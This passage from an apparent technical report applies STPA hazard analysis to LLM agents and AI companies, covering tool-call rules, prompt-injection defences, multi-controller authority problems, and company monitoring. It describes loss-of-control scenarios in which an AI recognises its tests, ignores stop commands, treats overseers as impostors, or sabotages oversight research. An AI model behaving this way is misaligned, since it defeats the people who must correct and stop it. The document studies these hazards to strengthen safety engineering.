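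Doshi and colleagues begin with the people affected and turn what each person values into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss, and the other attendees value prompt notice, so a delay is one too. They then ask which behaviour could cause each loss, write requirements against it, and translate these into two rules that a program can check:

- **Data flow:** Event details are private from anyone not attending. Anything derived from private data is at least as private, and no email may carry data that is private from its recipient.
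- **Tool order:** After each update to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to every attendee.

A program outside the agent would intercept each tool call and compare it with these rules. It would block some calls, require others, let others through, and ask the user about doubtful ones. The program needs labels to do this, so Doshi and colleagues propose labeling every tool with what it can do, how confidential its data is, and how far to trust its output. If a calendar entry is labeled "private" and the email tool is labeled "writes to the outside", the program can stop the entry from being emailed without interpreting its text. The label plays the same role as the yes-or-no variable that reduced 10,000 histories to two.

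Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a model written in Alloy, whose analyser checks every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules and the confirmation steps, it found none, and ordinary rescheduling was still possible. This is relative completeness, since the result holds for the modelled tools and assumes correct labels. The researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

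Their procedure also goes directly from losses to dangerous behaviour, without a table of the four types, so the completeness of the types doesn't guarantee that their list of requirements is complete. The rules can also conflict. For example, they suggest a cautious policy that blocks all email once the agent has listed the calendar. An agent that must list the calendar to find a conflict could then never send the notice that the tool-order rule requires. They also suggest milder policies, such as hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes.

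Hong and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Doshi's, later examined rules for three agents: an airline's support agent, a car's voice assistant and the medical-records assistant. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74 per cent). Nearly all of those needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The remaining rules concerned matters such as tone, invented facts and judgement. One barred the airline's agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked. Code could enforce a cruder version that requires the customer to type the exact word "compensation", but customers who phrased the request differently would get nothing.

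### Fitting the agent to the analysis

If nobody can list what an agent might do, engineers can restrict it to a fixed list of actions. The provider could let its agent choose one of three reasons for a refund, send one of 40 standard messages, or escalate, for a total of 44 commands. Ordinary code would calculate the refund amounts, and software would reject any other command from the agent. The claim that the control structure contains all of the agent's actions would then be true by design. With six yes-or-no context variables, the table would have 2 × 44 × 2⁶ = 5,632 cases, using the same counting method as for the train doors. A few general rules could settle most of them.

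*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a strict form of this, in which the model picks from predefined actions and never sees their results. Text in those results can't steer the model, although text in the user's request still can. In a looser form, the agent fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. Planted text can't add a tool call, but it can change the body of an email the agent already planned to send. *SPA* (2026) extends such planning to agents that keep information between requests. The agent's complete plan is available before any tool runs, so a checker can judge one sequence instead of 100,000.

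The type of each parameter also matters, because a tool that accepts any program as input allows more actions than an analyst can list, even if the tool itself is easy to name. *HALLPERM* (Alam, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) tested tool calls by language models and found no privilege escalation in calls to high-risk tools, such as those that run code or query a database, but rated more than 80 per cent of these calls as unsafe in intent.

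Restricting an agent might be expected to make it less useful. Hong and colleagues measured this by giving the medical-records assistant, running on GPT-5, 300 tasks under three arrangements:

| Tools | Tasks completed | Tasks that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| General web requests that the agent writes itself | 64% | 39% |
| Eight specific tools | 59% | 23% |
| The same eight tools with 23 enforced rules | 67% | 0% |

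The count is zero by construction, because it covers only the rules that the software enforces. Enforcing them did not reduce the number of completed tasks. The rise from 59 to 67 per cent was statistically significant, though the difference between 64 and 67 could be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent reads the error message and tries a safer approach. Newer models probably break fewer rules without enforcement, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o on the airline tasks (20 per cent against 52).

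For a fixed job, then, the loss may be small. But the experiment used only tasks that the eight tools could handle, so it could not measure what happens when a request fits none of them. A customer who has received a stranger's bill, for example, may have to wait for a human because none of the 40 standard messages applies. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off and suggests rules that tighten when the system is uncertain or suspects an attack. Such rules would block fewer harmless requests, but they depend on recognising the attack.

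General-purpose agents lose much more usefulness when their actions are restricted. A coding agent limited to 44 commands would be little use to most programmers. Hong and colleagues reviewed 55 safety and security benchmarks for general-purpose agents and found none with checkable rules that applied across tasks, while five of the 25 benchmarks for specialised agents had them. Doshi and colleagues confine their proposal to narrow agents and accept some loss of autonomy in return for guarantees.

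*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) objects that rules derived from STPA depend on designers listing the hazards in advance. It proposes checking each action against the live state of the system before the action takes effect. This would help with the duplicate refund if the live state included the morning's payment by phone. But somebody still has to write the policy that forbids a second payment, and that policy won't cover a hazard nobody thought of either.

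The provider might reasonably compromise by limiting the agent to listed actions for anything that involves money or account data and allowing free text for everything else. The agent could then no longer pay a refund outside the rules, but it could still tell a customer to open the power supply of a plugged-in router.

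## Several controllers with authority over one AI system

Suppose the internet provider's operations manager raises the limit for unreviewed refunds from $200 to $500, because the agent has judged refunds well for a year. In the same week, the vendor replaces the language model. The new model passes the vendor's tests, but it too readily believes customers who say they have returned expensive equipment. With a careful reviewer, either change would be safe without the other:

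| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of $200 | Safe, as before | The agent proposes some wrong refunds of $300 or $400, and the reviewer rejects them |
| Limit of $500 | The agent pays refunds of $300 or $400 without review and gets them right | The agent pays wrong refunds that nobody reviews [H-1] |

Two safeguards can also fail because the people responsible for each one rely on the other. Suppose the reviewer approves a $700 refund mainly because the monitor has not suspended the agent, but the engineers who built the monitor had it ignore refunds that large because a human reviews them. Then nobody examines the largest refunds.

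Standard STPA considers control actions one at a time. The provider's agent can receive seven commands from the controllers above it. The manager can change the policy, the targets or the limit, or restart the agent. The vendor can replace the model, the reviewer can approve a refund, and the monitor can suspend the agent. This count treats rejecting a refund as not approving it. Each command is either given or not given, which makes 2 × 7 = 14 cases before the analyst adds any context. The seven commands together have 2⁷ = 128 combinations. An analyst could check only the 21 possible pairs, at four cases each, or 84 in total. Those cases would include a new limit combined with a new model, but not a hazard that needs three commands to coincide.

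### Other controllers' commands as context

A defender of standard STPA can reply that it already covers the joint cases, because another controller's command is part of the context. An analyst would record "the manager raises the limit when the vendor has installed a model that nobody has tested on large refunds [H-1]" as an ordinary unsafe control action of the "providing" type.

The reply is correct because the earlier proof still works if the log records commands from every controller instead of just one. STPA's types of unsafe control action therefore remain complete for any number of controllers.

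But the analyst will write that entry only after realising that the model's version matters to the manager's decision. Thomas's procedure for the train doors takes its context variables from the hazards, and H-1 concerns refunds that customers are not due, without referring to the model or the limit. An analyst could easily fill in the manager's row with contexts such as rising fraud and never consider the vendor.

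One remedy is to automatically include the other commands as context variables when analysing each command. Each of the seven commands would then have 2⁶ = 64 contexts, and the table would have 14 × 64 = 896 cases. This is seven times the 128 joint combinations, because each combination appears once under each command. An analyst who applied this remedy thoroughly would therefore do more work than one who listed the combinations directly.

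Step four gives analysts another chance to find these interactions. The standard prompts include conflicting control actions, and *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) also lists faulty communication with another controller. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives an example from a fleet of uncrewed aircraft, in which software proposes a plan and a human operator approves it. The unsafe control action is approving the plan too late, when it no longer serves the mission. One cause is that the software revises the plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new version.

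An analyst can find that interaction by starting from the operator, because the software supplies the plans that the operator reads. In the provider's diagram, however, the manager and the vendor both act on the agent but send each other nothing, so tracing the manager's feedback would not lead to the vendor.

### STPA-Teaming

Kopeikin and colleagues call STPA powerful but say that it needs more guidance for controllers that work together. They contrast an autopilot with a human team. A pilot sets the autopilot's goal, supervises it and intervenes, while members of a team also swap roles, change what each may decide and complete one another's tasks. They identify nine such *collaborative control dynamics*, shown here with examples from the internet provider:

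| Dynamic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | Controllers coordinate directly with each other | The reviewer and the phone staff agree on who will call a customer |
| Mutually closing control loops | Each controller supplies part of a loop | The agent gathers the facts for a large refund, and the reviewer approves it |
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers' process models agree where they need to | The agent and the phone staff both know what the company has already refunded |
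| Shared authority | Several controllers can give the same command | The agent and the phone staff can both issue refunds |
| Transfer of authority | One controller hands a task to another | The agent passes an angry customer to a human |
| Dynamic authority | A controller's powers change | The agent may pay larger refunds during an outage |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The order of command changes | In an emergency, a network engineer gives the manager instructions |
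| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave | The provider adds a second agent for billing questions |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers come and go | The reviewer can't reach the manager at weekends |

Kopeikin and colleagues used these dynamics to classify 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. In this sample, which they do not present as representative, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already in use. They also classified interactions by seven structural features. Two are especially relevant to AI bought from a supplier: whether the controllers were designed together or first interacted in operation, and whether they cooperate, oppose each other or have mixed motives.

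In a 2024 MIT thesis, Kopeikin turned this framework into STPA-Teaming, a method that changes steps two to four of STPA. In step two, the analyst uses a generic control structure in which each controller has a model of its collaborators as well as of the controlled process. For the provider, the analyst would ask what the manager believes about the vendor's plans.

In step three, the analyst looks for *unsafe combinations of control actions*. If two controllers, c₁ and c₂, can each give two commands, u₁ and u₂, the table needs 2⁴ = 16 rows, each with four yes-or-no entries. In one row, for example, c₁ gives neither command and c₂ gives only u₂. Eight more rows cover timing, such as "c₁ starts u₁ before c₂ ends u₂". For each row, the analyst looks for a context in which the combination leads to a hazard.

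If u₁ is "raise the limit" and u₂ is "replace the model", only four of the 16 rows remain, because the manager can't replace the model and the vendor can't raise the limit. These are the four cells of the table that opened this section. The analyst no longer has to think of pairing the two commands, but still has to know enough about new models to see that the pair is dangerous.

Kopeikin's procedure considers four kinds of trouble with authority:

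- **Gaps:** nobody gives a command that the situation requires.
- **Overlaps:** several controllers give commands that duplicate or contradict one another.
- **Transfers:** a task gets lost, or two controllers do it, as authority passes between them.
- **Mismatches:** a controller's authority does not fit its responsibility. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, see such mismatches increasing as aircraft automation takes on new roles.

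In step four, the analyst explains how each unsafe combination could arise. The analyst first considers causes inside each controller, then causes connected with the nine dynamics, and then other causes, such as bad feedback.

### Keeping the combinations manageable

If each of *n* controllers can give each of *m* commands, there are 2ⁿᵐ combinations of commands given and not given. With three controllers and four commands, there are 4,096. Kopeikin limits this growth with an abstraction-based algorithm that also automates part of the search.

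Abstraction reduces the number of cases an analyst must examine. Suppose five parties can each stop the provider's agent, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The analyst could sort these into three groups: nobody stops the agent (1 combination), exactly one party does (5), or more than one does (26). If the agent is leaking customer data, the first group is a gap because nobody issues the stop command that is needed. If the analyst finds that several stop commands at once do no harm, the 26 combinations in the last group don't need to be examined separately.

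This shortcut is safe only if the members of a group are alike in every way that matters. The group "exactly one party stops the agent" includes both the monitor suspending it for everyone and a customer closing a single chat while the agent keeps leaking data to others. An analyst who marks the whole group as safe will miss the second case. Grouping therefore depends on the same kind of judgement as choosing values for the train doors, where "open" and "closed" left out a partly open door.

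### What the aircraft studies found

Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a system in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, because the method's new steps address interactions for which standard STPA offers little guidance. But this was the second analysis of the system, and the method's designer carried it out, so the comparison has the same weakness as the trials of Thomas's four classes.

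In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, Bishop applied STPA to an early design for laser links between aircraft. The link needs a clear line of sight and precise pointing, so the aircraft must coordinate throughout the flight. Bishop found that flawed coordination, as well as failed parts, could interrupt communication. Leveson supervised both theses.

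Johnson, also supervised by Leveson, introduced an earlier extension, STPA-Coordination, in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017). Kopeikin lists combinations of commands, whereas Johnson gives the analyst four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of good coordination to check, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Johnson compared the results with an official hazard analysis of bringing uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations, and reports additional hazardous scenarios. The method takes some effort to document. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues spent 54 hours modelling one case, an uncrewed "loyal wingman", in a standard engineering language (*Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, 2024).

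*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026), a recent application from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, examines a five-day course in which trainees managed up to three drones and alternated between the roles of mission operator and vehicle operator. During the switches, trainees sometimes couldn't tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a peer, which delayed tasks. Frequent alerts such as "new detection" also caused operators to miss other cues. The paper recommends interface cues and training that help operators tell orders from suggestions.

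They credit the method with "a level of analytical completeness not achievable through ad-hoc methods". The evidence for this is thin. Observers had already recorded coordination problems on the course, which prompted the analysis. The team found breakdowns under all nine elements, so every heading was useful, but that doesn't show how many hazards fell outside them. The confusion over orders is still a valuable finding, because two operators could each know the job well and still fail as a pair.

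### Developer, deployer, user, monitor and regulator

No published work appears to apply STPA-Teaming or STPA-Coordination to LLM agents. The nearest work, *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024), describes an AI assistant that would help pilots fly around bad weather or choose another airport. The researchers planned to build on Kopeikin's approach in their STPA, but the project was half finished and they had no results to report.

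Researchers who use STPA on general AI systems have mostly analysed single actions. Carlucci and colleagues examine each control action around a company's coding agent in its context. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* acknowledges that it does not yet fully deal with multiple agents, mixed human and AI controllers, or systems that no single controller runs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers several agents at once, but within a single organisation. In *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems*, McDermott and Folds (2024) come closer to divided authority. They use STPA to study transfers of authority between people and AI, including unauthorised ones, in a fictional company that wants to improve its customer service.

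Nothing in Kopeikin's four questions is specific to aircraft, so the provider could try them on its own agent. The vendor is the developer, the provider is the deployer and the customer is the user. The monitor is already in the diagram, and a consumer regulator joins it here:

| Question | A possible finding |
|---|---|
| Gap: what if nobody acts? | A new model overpays at fifty companies. Each company sees a few odd refunds, the monitor reads only one company's log, and the vendor and the regulator both wait for complaints |
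| Overlap: what if two parties act? | A customer disputes a charge through her bank and gets the money back. The agent refunds the same charge [H-1] |
| Transfer: what if a task changes hands? | The agent tells a customer that a human has taken over, but no human has accepted the case [H-2] |
| Mismatch: does each party have the power its duties require? | The regulator holds the provider responsible for the agent's mistakes, but only the vendor can retrain the model |

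The overlap is another reason to treat the customer as a controller, because she issues a command of her own when she files the bank dispute. Her dispute may be reasonable, and the agent's refund may be too if the account record doesn't show the dispute.

Her place in the control diagram is less clear. She can't overrule the agent, and it can't stop her from going to the bank. *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (2024) discusses a similar problem in cars. Earlier extensions of STPA put the human at the top of the diagram, which suits a driver who supervises the automation but not one who steers alongside it, since neither is then simply above the other.

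If the agent gives up a case before a human accepts it, the customer waits, and if the agent keeps working on the case after the human has started, both may issue a refund. The provider could require the agent to remain responsible for the case until a named person accepts it, and could have software block the agent's refunds from then on.

The gap and the mismatch are harder for the provider to fix because the solution depends partly on other organisations. The provider can list "the vendor withdraws the model" as a command, but it may not know what evidence would lead the vendor to issue it, or which other companies have seen the same fault. A joint analysis would help, though the vendor may not want to show customers how it makes such decisions. Aircraft designers who build a team of controllers together have an easier task.

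The provider can deal with the new limit and the new model on its own if it can detect which version of the model is running. It could have software reset the limit to $200 whenever the version changes, and let the manager raise it again only after the new model passes a test on large refunds.

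## STPA studies of AI companies and their governance

The internet provider depends on its vendor but can't see who at the vendor would decide to withdraw a faulty model. A few outside researchers have used what companies like the vendor publish to draw control structures for these companies, which develop the most advanced AI models.

### A typical AI company, rebuilt from public documents

Carlucci and colleagues made the fullest attempt at an STPA study of an AI company, one whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. The agent can change the company's software and infrastructure, and possibly the tools for training and testing later models. They use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably limit, audit, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

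Carlucci and colleagues assembled their generic company from the safety policies and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from laws such as California's SB 53, which requires developers to assess catastrophic risks. They assume it already has many safeguards. An AI monitor reads the agents' sessions, software filters the alerts, and a small team reads the remaining ones. Engineers also review the agents' code before it is merged into the main codebase. OpenAI reports that its monitor covers about 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic, and Anthropic reports that people read roughly thirty summaries a week.

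The analysis has six losses: proprietary information, ethical and safety standards, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over the company's own systems. It has eight hazards:

- The agent has more permissions than its task needs.
- The company uses the agent's output without an effective independent check.
- Only automated filters decide what monitoring data people see.
- The safeguards do not match the model's real abilities.
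- The agent works on problems beyond those it has been validated for.
- The agent acts faster than its overseers can detect and intervene.
- The agent influences the tests, monitors or training data used to judge it.
- Other systems depend on the agent so heavily that nobody can safely shut it down.

All six losses are losses to the company. Carlucci and colleagues treat harm to society as a loss for a higher-level stakeholder and leave it out to keep the boundary clear. Harm to the public therefore enters the analysis only if it also harms the company, for example by damaging its reputation.

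### Who is in charge, according to the documents

Carlucci and colleagues first look for gaps in the published rules. They use Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming introduced in a 2015 MIT thesis. Before a detailed design exists, engineers apply STECA to a document that describes who will control a system and how. AI companies publish no such document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from their sources.

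They then made a first pass using only company publications and laws in force. They gave each control relationship a row with its controller, control action, controlled process and feedback, and wrote "absent" for any element missing from the sources. They used the rows to derive requirements that the published plan must meet to make sense. In a second pass, they compared these requirements with outside research, whistleblower accounts and investigative reports, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown.

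The first pass produced 15 controllers, 21 rows and about 50 gaps. The documents describe monitoring and code review in detail, and most gaps there concern numbers, such as whether people look at an alert soon enough. The documents are much thinner on who sets policy. Four control actions have no named controller:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires
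- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model if the company loses confidence in it
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent

Another four safeguards have a named enforcer but no named author for their rules. One is a filter that lets the agent run only the commands on a list. The filter could work correctly and still allow a dangerous command that someone should have removed from the list.

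Carlucci and colleagues also report that one officer can expand a model's deployment, by allowing temporary internal use before a full audit, while no named controller can reduce it. This overstates the gap, because in their own table the same officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. However, the documents name no one who would pause a model already in use, and they describe no feedback the officer could use to decide when to restrict one.

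### Stop commands that come too late

For the STPA itself, Carlucci and colleagues reduce the company to three controllers with seven control actions:

| Controller | Control actions |
|---|---|
| Safety and security team | Kills an instance of the agent; replaces its output with a trusted model's |
| Software engineer | Kills an instance; sends chat commands; changes permissions |
| AI agent | Writes code; runs commands on the computer |

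The STPA omits the officer from the STECA analysis and the four control actions that nobody is responsible for, so it has no row for a failure to pause a model across the company or to report an incident. Carlucci and colleagues ran the two methods in parallel but recommend that future analysts run STECA first, so that the gaps it finds can inform the STPA.

The three controllers still produce 22 unsafe control actions. Carlucci and colleagues single out one in which the safety team kills an instance after it has produced harmful output. The team may see the danger but have to wait for the company's decision procedure. The alert may sit in a queue or be lost among routine alerts. Or the command may arrive promptly, but after automated systems have picked up the harmful code.

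The public documents suggest that the delay could be serious, because human review of an alert comes about 30 minutes after an interaction ends, when there may be no running instance left to kill. In the most autonomous work, the generic company also uses automated classifiers that can block single actions immediately, but only those they flag as risky. Carlucci and colleagues derive a more general requirement that the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output until the overseers can keep up.

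Their table of unsafe control actions also has gaps. The timing cell for "replaces its output" contains only a dash, yet replacing harmful code after it has run is dangerous for the same reason as a late kill command. The timing cell for running commands is empty too, although the agent could run one after an engineer has told it to stop, a problem the table does list for writing code. A reader can find both omissions in a few minutes but would not find the missing officer that quickly.

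Carlucci and colleagues call their results "exploratory rather than exhaustive" and expect a full application to find more unsafe control actions. They generated about 250 loss scenarios from the 22 entries and merged them into 35 general ones that cover all four of Thomas's classes. In one scenario, an engineer removes a permission, but the agent keeps using a credential issued before the change.

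### Controls that wear down in ordinary use

The third method is the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book. Analysts using FRAM describe a system as a set of activities that feed into one another. They then ask what happens if several activities vary at once, each within its normal range. This combined variation can cause an accident even though no single activity has failed.

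Carlucci and colleagues model six activities. A developer directs the agent, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether to merge it, and the monitoring team examines the sessions. In the background, one group provides the computing infrastructure and another sets policies. The analysis yields four ways for the controls to erode:

- **Drift in the same direction.** Exceptions to permissions pile up, the company deletes alerts that have never caught anything, and reviewers face more code. Each adjustment is reasonable, but the same pressures act on every safeguard, so all of them weaken together.
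- **A new model.** The agent changes overnight, while the monitoring is still calibrated to the old one.
- **A codebase full of the agent's work.** The agent's code and tests become the standard for judging its later code, including any bias they contain.
- **Review that starts from the agent's explanation.** The reviewer reads the explanation with the code and confirms what the agent meant to do instead of judging the code independently.

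They present these as findings that STPA would not produce, because analysts use STPA to look for flaws in the designed controls. The difference may be due as much to what was modeled as to the method, since only the FRAM model includes the people who set policies. If the STPA control structure had included a policy team, an analyst could have written "the policy team does not update the alert thresholds when the company installs a new model", which is an ordinary unsafe control action. The explanation that sways a reviewer is also a familiar kind of misleading feedback. FRAM's contribution is more convincing for drift, where no single adjustment looks unsafe and an analyst checking them row by row might approve them all.

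FRAM is designed for work that analysts have observed, but the analysts in this study had only documents describing how people are supposed to work. FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and machines doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitor. Carlucci and colleagues dropped two further patterns, one because it was unrealistic under the assumed safeguards and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. They have not confirmed that any of the remaining four occurs in a real company, and they decline to rank the hazards without data on how often things go wrong.

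### The case for a structured method

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) argues that AI companies need a more systematic way to find hazards. Their safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts, but described no systematic method. In a talk, *STPA & AI Control* (2025), Mylius asks how someone building a safety case can be confident that they have covered everything important.

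The argument is sound within its limits, since a workshop's list of hazards doesn't show where the participants looked. The evidence about the companies is weaker, because a company may use a structured method without describing it. Mylius recommends that companies name their method in their frameworks. Companies without a structured method could start by having one or two people apply STPA to a single threat, compare the results with the company's existing analysis, and record the cost.

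Mylius proposes STPA partly as a check on existing safety cases. The analyst identifies loss scenarios, then looks for the part of the safety case that addresses each one. In a demonstration on a published safety case sketch, this revealed causes that were not explicit in the sketch, including commercial pressure to delay a shutdown.

But Mylius acknowledges that the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. No second team spent the same time on it with an unstructured method for comparison.

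Mylius assumes that a threat model already exists and takes the analysis's 18 hazards from it. If an STPA used to check a safety case starts from the same list of hazards as the safety case, it can find causes that the safety case missed, but both will omit any hazard missing from the list. Mylius does expect loss scenarios to suggest new threats sometimes. It would be safer to have another team write its own losses and hazards before seeing the safety case.

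### From STPA results to a safety argument

Mylius also describes a pattern for building a safety case directly from an STPA. It starts with the claim that the system is safe to deploy and breaks this down in eight links until it reaches evidence. Here is the pattern applied to the internet provider's agent, with what each link takes to be complete:

| Link | The provider's agent | What has to be complete |
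|---|---|---|
| 1. The system is safe in a stated context | The agent is safe to use for customer support | The description of how people will use it |
| 2. Safety means preventing certain losses | Customers lose money, the company overpays, private information leaks | The list of losses |
| 3. Each loss gets its own claim | "The company does not pay out money it does not owe" | Nothing further |
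| 4. Preventing certain hazards prevents the loss | The company must not pay refunds that customers are not due | The hazards that can lead to this loss |
| 5. Certain control actions prevent each hazard | The agent issues refunds and the reviewer approves large ones | The controllers and their control actions |
| 6. Each control action can be unsafe in certain ways | The agent refunds the same router twice | The contexts; the four types are complete |
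| 7. Each unsafe control action has loss scenarios | The older billing program has not updated the record | The causes; Thomas's four classes are complete |
| 8. Evidence shows that the mitigations work | Tests show that both billing programs post to one record before the agent can pay | The conditions that the tests cover |

The fourth link shows the logic. If L is a loss and H₁ to Hₙ are the listed hazards, the argument needs

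L → (H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ)

This means that the loss can't happen unless at least one listed hazard happens. If that is true and the company prevents every listed hazard, it prevents the loss. If the analyst has omitted a hazard that can cause the loss, the statement is false, and better evidence about the listed hazards won't make it true. The splits into losses, unsafe control actions and loss scenarios work the same way.

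Mylius writes that the pattern makes it possible to "build confidence" that the safety case has missed no causal factors. This claim is most justified for links 6 and 7, where the analyst has fixed categories to work through, and least justified for link 2, where the provider's list still omits injury.

The pattern also has a gap at link 7. It attaches loss scenarios only to unsafe control actions, and Mylius's glossary defines a loss scenario as something that leads to an unsafe control action. This definition excludes the case where a monitor correctly suspends the agent but forty payments are already in the bank's queue. The provider can close the gap by using the broader definition in the *STPA Handbook*, which includes safe commands that fail to take effect.

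The pattern is still useful for maintenance. When the vendor replaces its model, the provider can follow the links upward from each test that used the old model to see which claims need new evidence. An assessor can also dispute one list at a time, such as the list of losses.

### Causes that are specific to AI

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues offer help with link 7. Their starting point is that STAMP already treats every accident as a loss of control in some loop, so a single framework might cover anything from a misbehaving chatbot to an AI that escapes its developer. They take the simplest loop, in which people control a system that contains an AI, and go round it looking for causes that depend on some trait of the AI. The text describes sixteen loss scenarios:

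| Part of the loop | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's decision rule | 5 | The AI acts faster than people can react |
| The controller's process model | 6 | People believe the AI is safe because it behaved well in tests, but it had recognised the tests |
| The controlled process | 4 | The AI follows only the commands that do not interfere with its own goals |
| Actuators and sensors | 1 | The AI treats the person ordering it to stop as an impostor |

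The handbook's prompts already cover a process that doesn't respond to a command. But an analyst used to brakes and valves would look for a broken part and might never consider a machine that understands the command and ignores it. The new list supplies specialist knowledge of such causes. Barrett and colleagues arrange the causes in two tables. The one for analysts traces the hazard back to the AI's traits, and the one for people designing safeguards or rules starts with the traits and leads to the hazard.

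They call the list preliminary and say that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique is guaranteed to find every hazard. They also leave open whether the approach works for AI far more capable than people. If nobody can control such a system, no effective control structure for it exists. They suggest that trying to draw one might still be worthwhile, because the designers could learn from it that they should not build the system.

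In their worked example, an intelligence agency has an AI agent read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. The analysis has one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and one hazard, an unidentified bomb threat. False alarms appear only as a performance target. The analysis does not count the arrest of an innocent person as a loss, so no control action is classed as unsafe for leading to one.

### Regulators and public oversight

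Neither study of loss of control looks closely at regulators. Barrett and colleagues mention them only as a source of missing or inadequate safety constraints, and Carlucci and colleagues do not analyze anything outside the company. *From Silos to Systems* predicts that STPA will help with AI governance because people have used it to improve governance in other fields. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI.

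According to *Risk Modelling — and Safety Engineering? — for AI Loss of Control* (2026), an essay by a former risk modeller at Britain's AI Security Institute, some of the institute's work drew on the theory underlying STPA, with a generic diagram from Leveson's book as a starting point. In the essay's version for AI, society, including regulators, courts and insurers, sits above the company's leadership, which oversees the research and deployment that shape the agent. At each level, the analyst asks whether the controller can observe, understand, decide and act well enough. For example, a regulator might have too few staff to understand what it sees, or the industry might have captured it.

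The essay also identifies a problem with the hierarchy. A capable agent can influence any level above it, for example by lobbying legislators or sabotaging the research meant to check it. Like the customer's email that works as a command, this influence travels up a diagram where only feedback should. The essay doesn't list unsafe control actions, so it sketches a control structure but is not an STPA.

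*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) contains the most complete analysis of public oversight, but it studies a much simpler system. Avola is a program that applies written welfare rules for a Dutch municipality, and caseworkers use its output to decide who is eligible for benefits. The control structure runs from the caseworker up through the aldermen and the city council to the ministry and parliament.

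The loss scenarios trace one wrongful refusal upward. Avola uses out-of-date records, and a caseworker trusts the result. The citizen complains, but if the municipality handles complaints one at a time, nobody notices a repeated error or asks the developer to fix it. The ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints, finds documents that mention "legal tests" without describing them. A civil society group that wants to sue can't get the error figures it would need as evidence. The ministry and parliament appear on the map, but none of the published unsafe control actions is theirs.

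### What a missing control means

Carlucci and colleagues don't claim that the four control actions with no stated owner lack one in practice, since a company may have someone responsible for pausing a model but not disclose this. They still treat the lack of disclosure as a finding, especially for the two duties required by law, which they expect outsiders to be able to verify. But a law can place a duty on a company without naming an office to carry it out, so a company that names no owner for a legal duty may still be fulfilling it.

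How much the silence reveals depends on whether the company would have published the control. Let q be the chance, before anyone reads the documents, that the control exists, and p the chance that a company with the control would describe it publicly. If companies never describe controls they don't have, the chance that an unmentioned control is really missing is

(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance (q) that a company has a given control. If there is a 90 per cent chance (p) that a company with the control publishes it, finding no public mention of it raises the chance that it is missing from 20 to about 71 per cent. If p is 10 per cent, the chance rises only to about 22 per cent. Companies have reason to publicise a safety committee and to keep quiet about the details of their monitoring, so a lack of public information is stronger evidence of a missing committee than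 of missing monitoring.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic company by combining the documents of several developers, so the structure could include a control that only one developer described. An "absent" entry therefore means that none of the documents supplied a controller, which is more informative than finding none in one company's documents. But a filled entry shows less about any single company, and perhaps no real developer has all 15 controllers.

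In the Dutch study, de Troya and colleagues drew their first map largely from the city's public register of algorithms. Six people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups then corrected it. Municipal staff added the aldermen, who approve or reject such systems before deployment, a control that did not appear in the register.

The register also made one safeguard look stronger than it was. It stated that the municipality had assessed Avola's effects on fundamental rights, but when de Troya and colleagues obtained the assessment, they found that the answer about error measurement described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". An analyst working only from the register would have drawn the assessment as a feedback channel, even though it carried almost no information about errors.

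If AI companies published everything, details of their monitoring could help someone evade it. Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies instead publish summary figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. The auditor could then ask who can pause a model already in use, and how long it took the last time.

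## Incentives, competition and culture in a control structure

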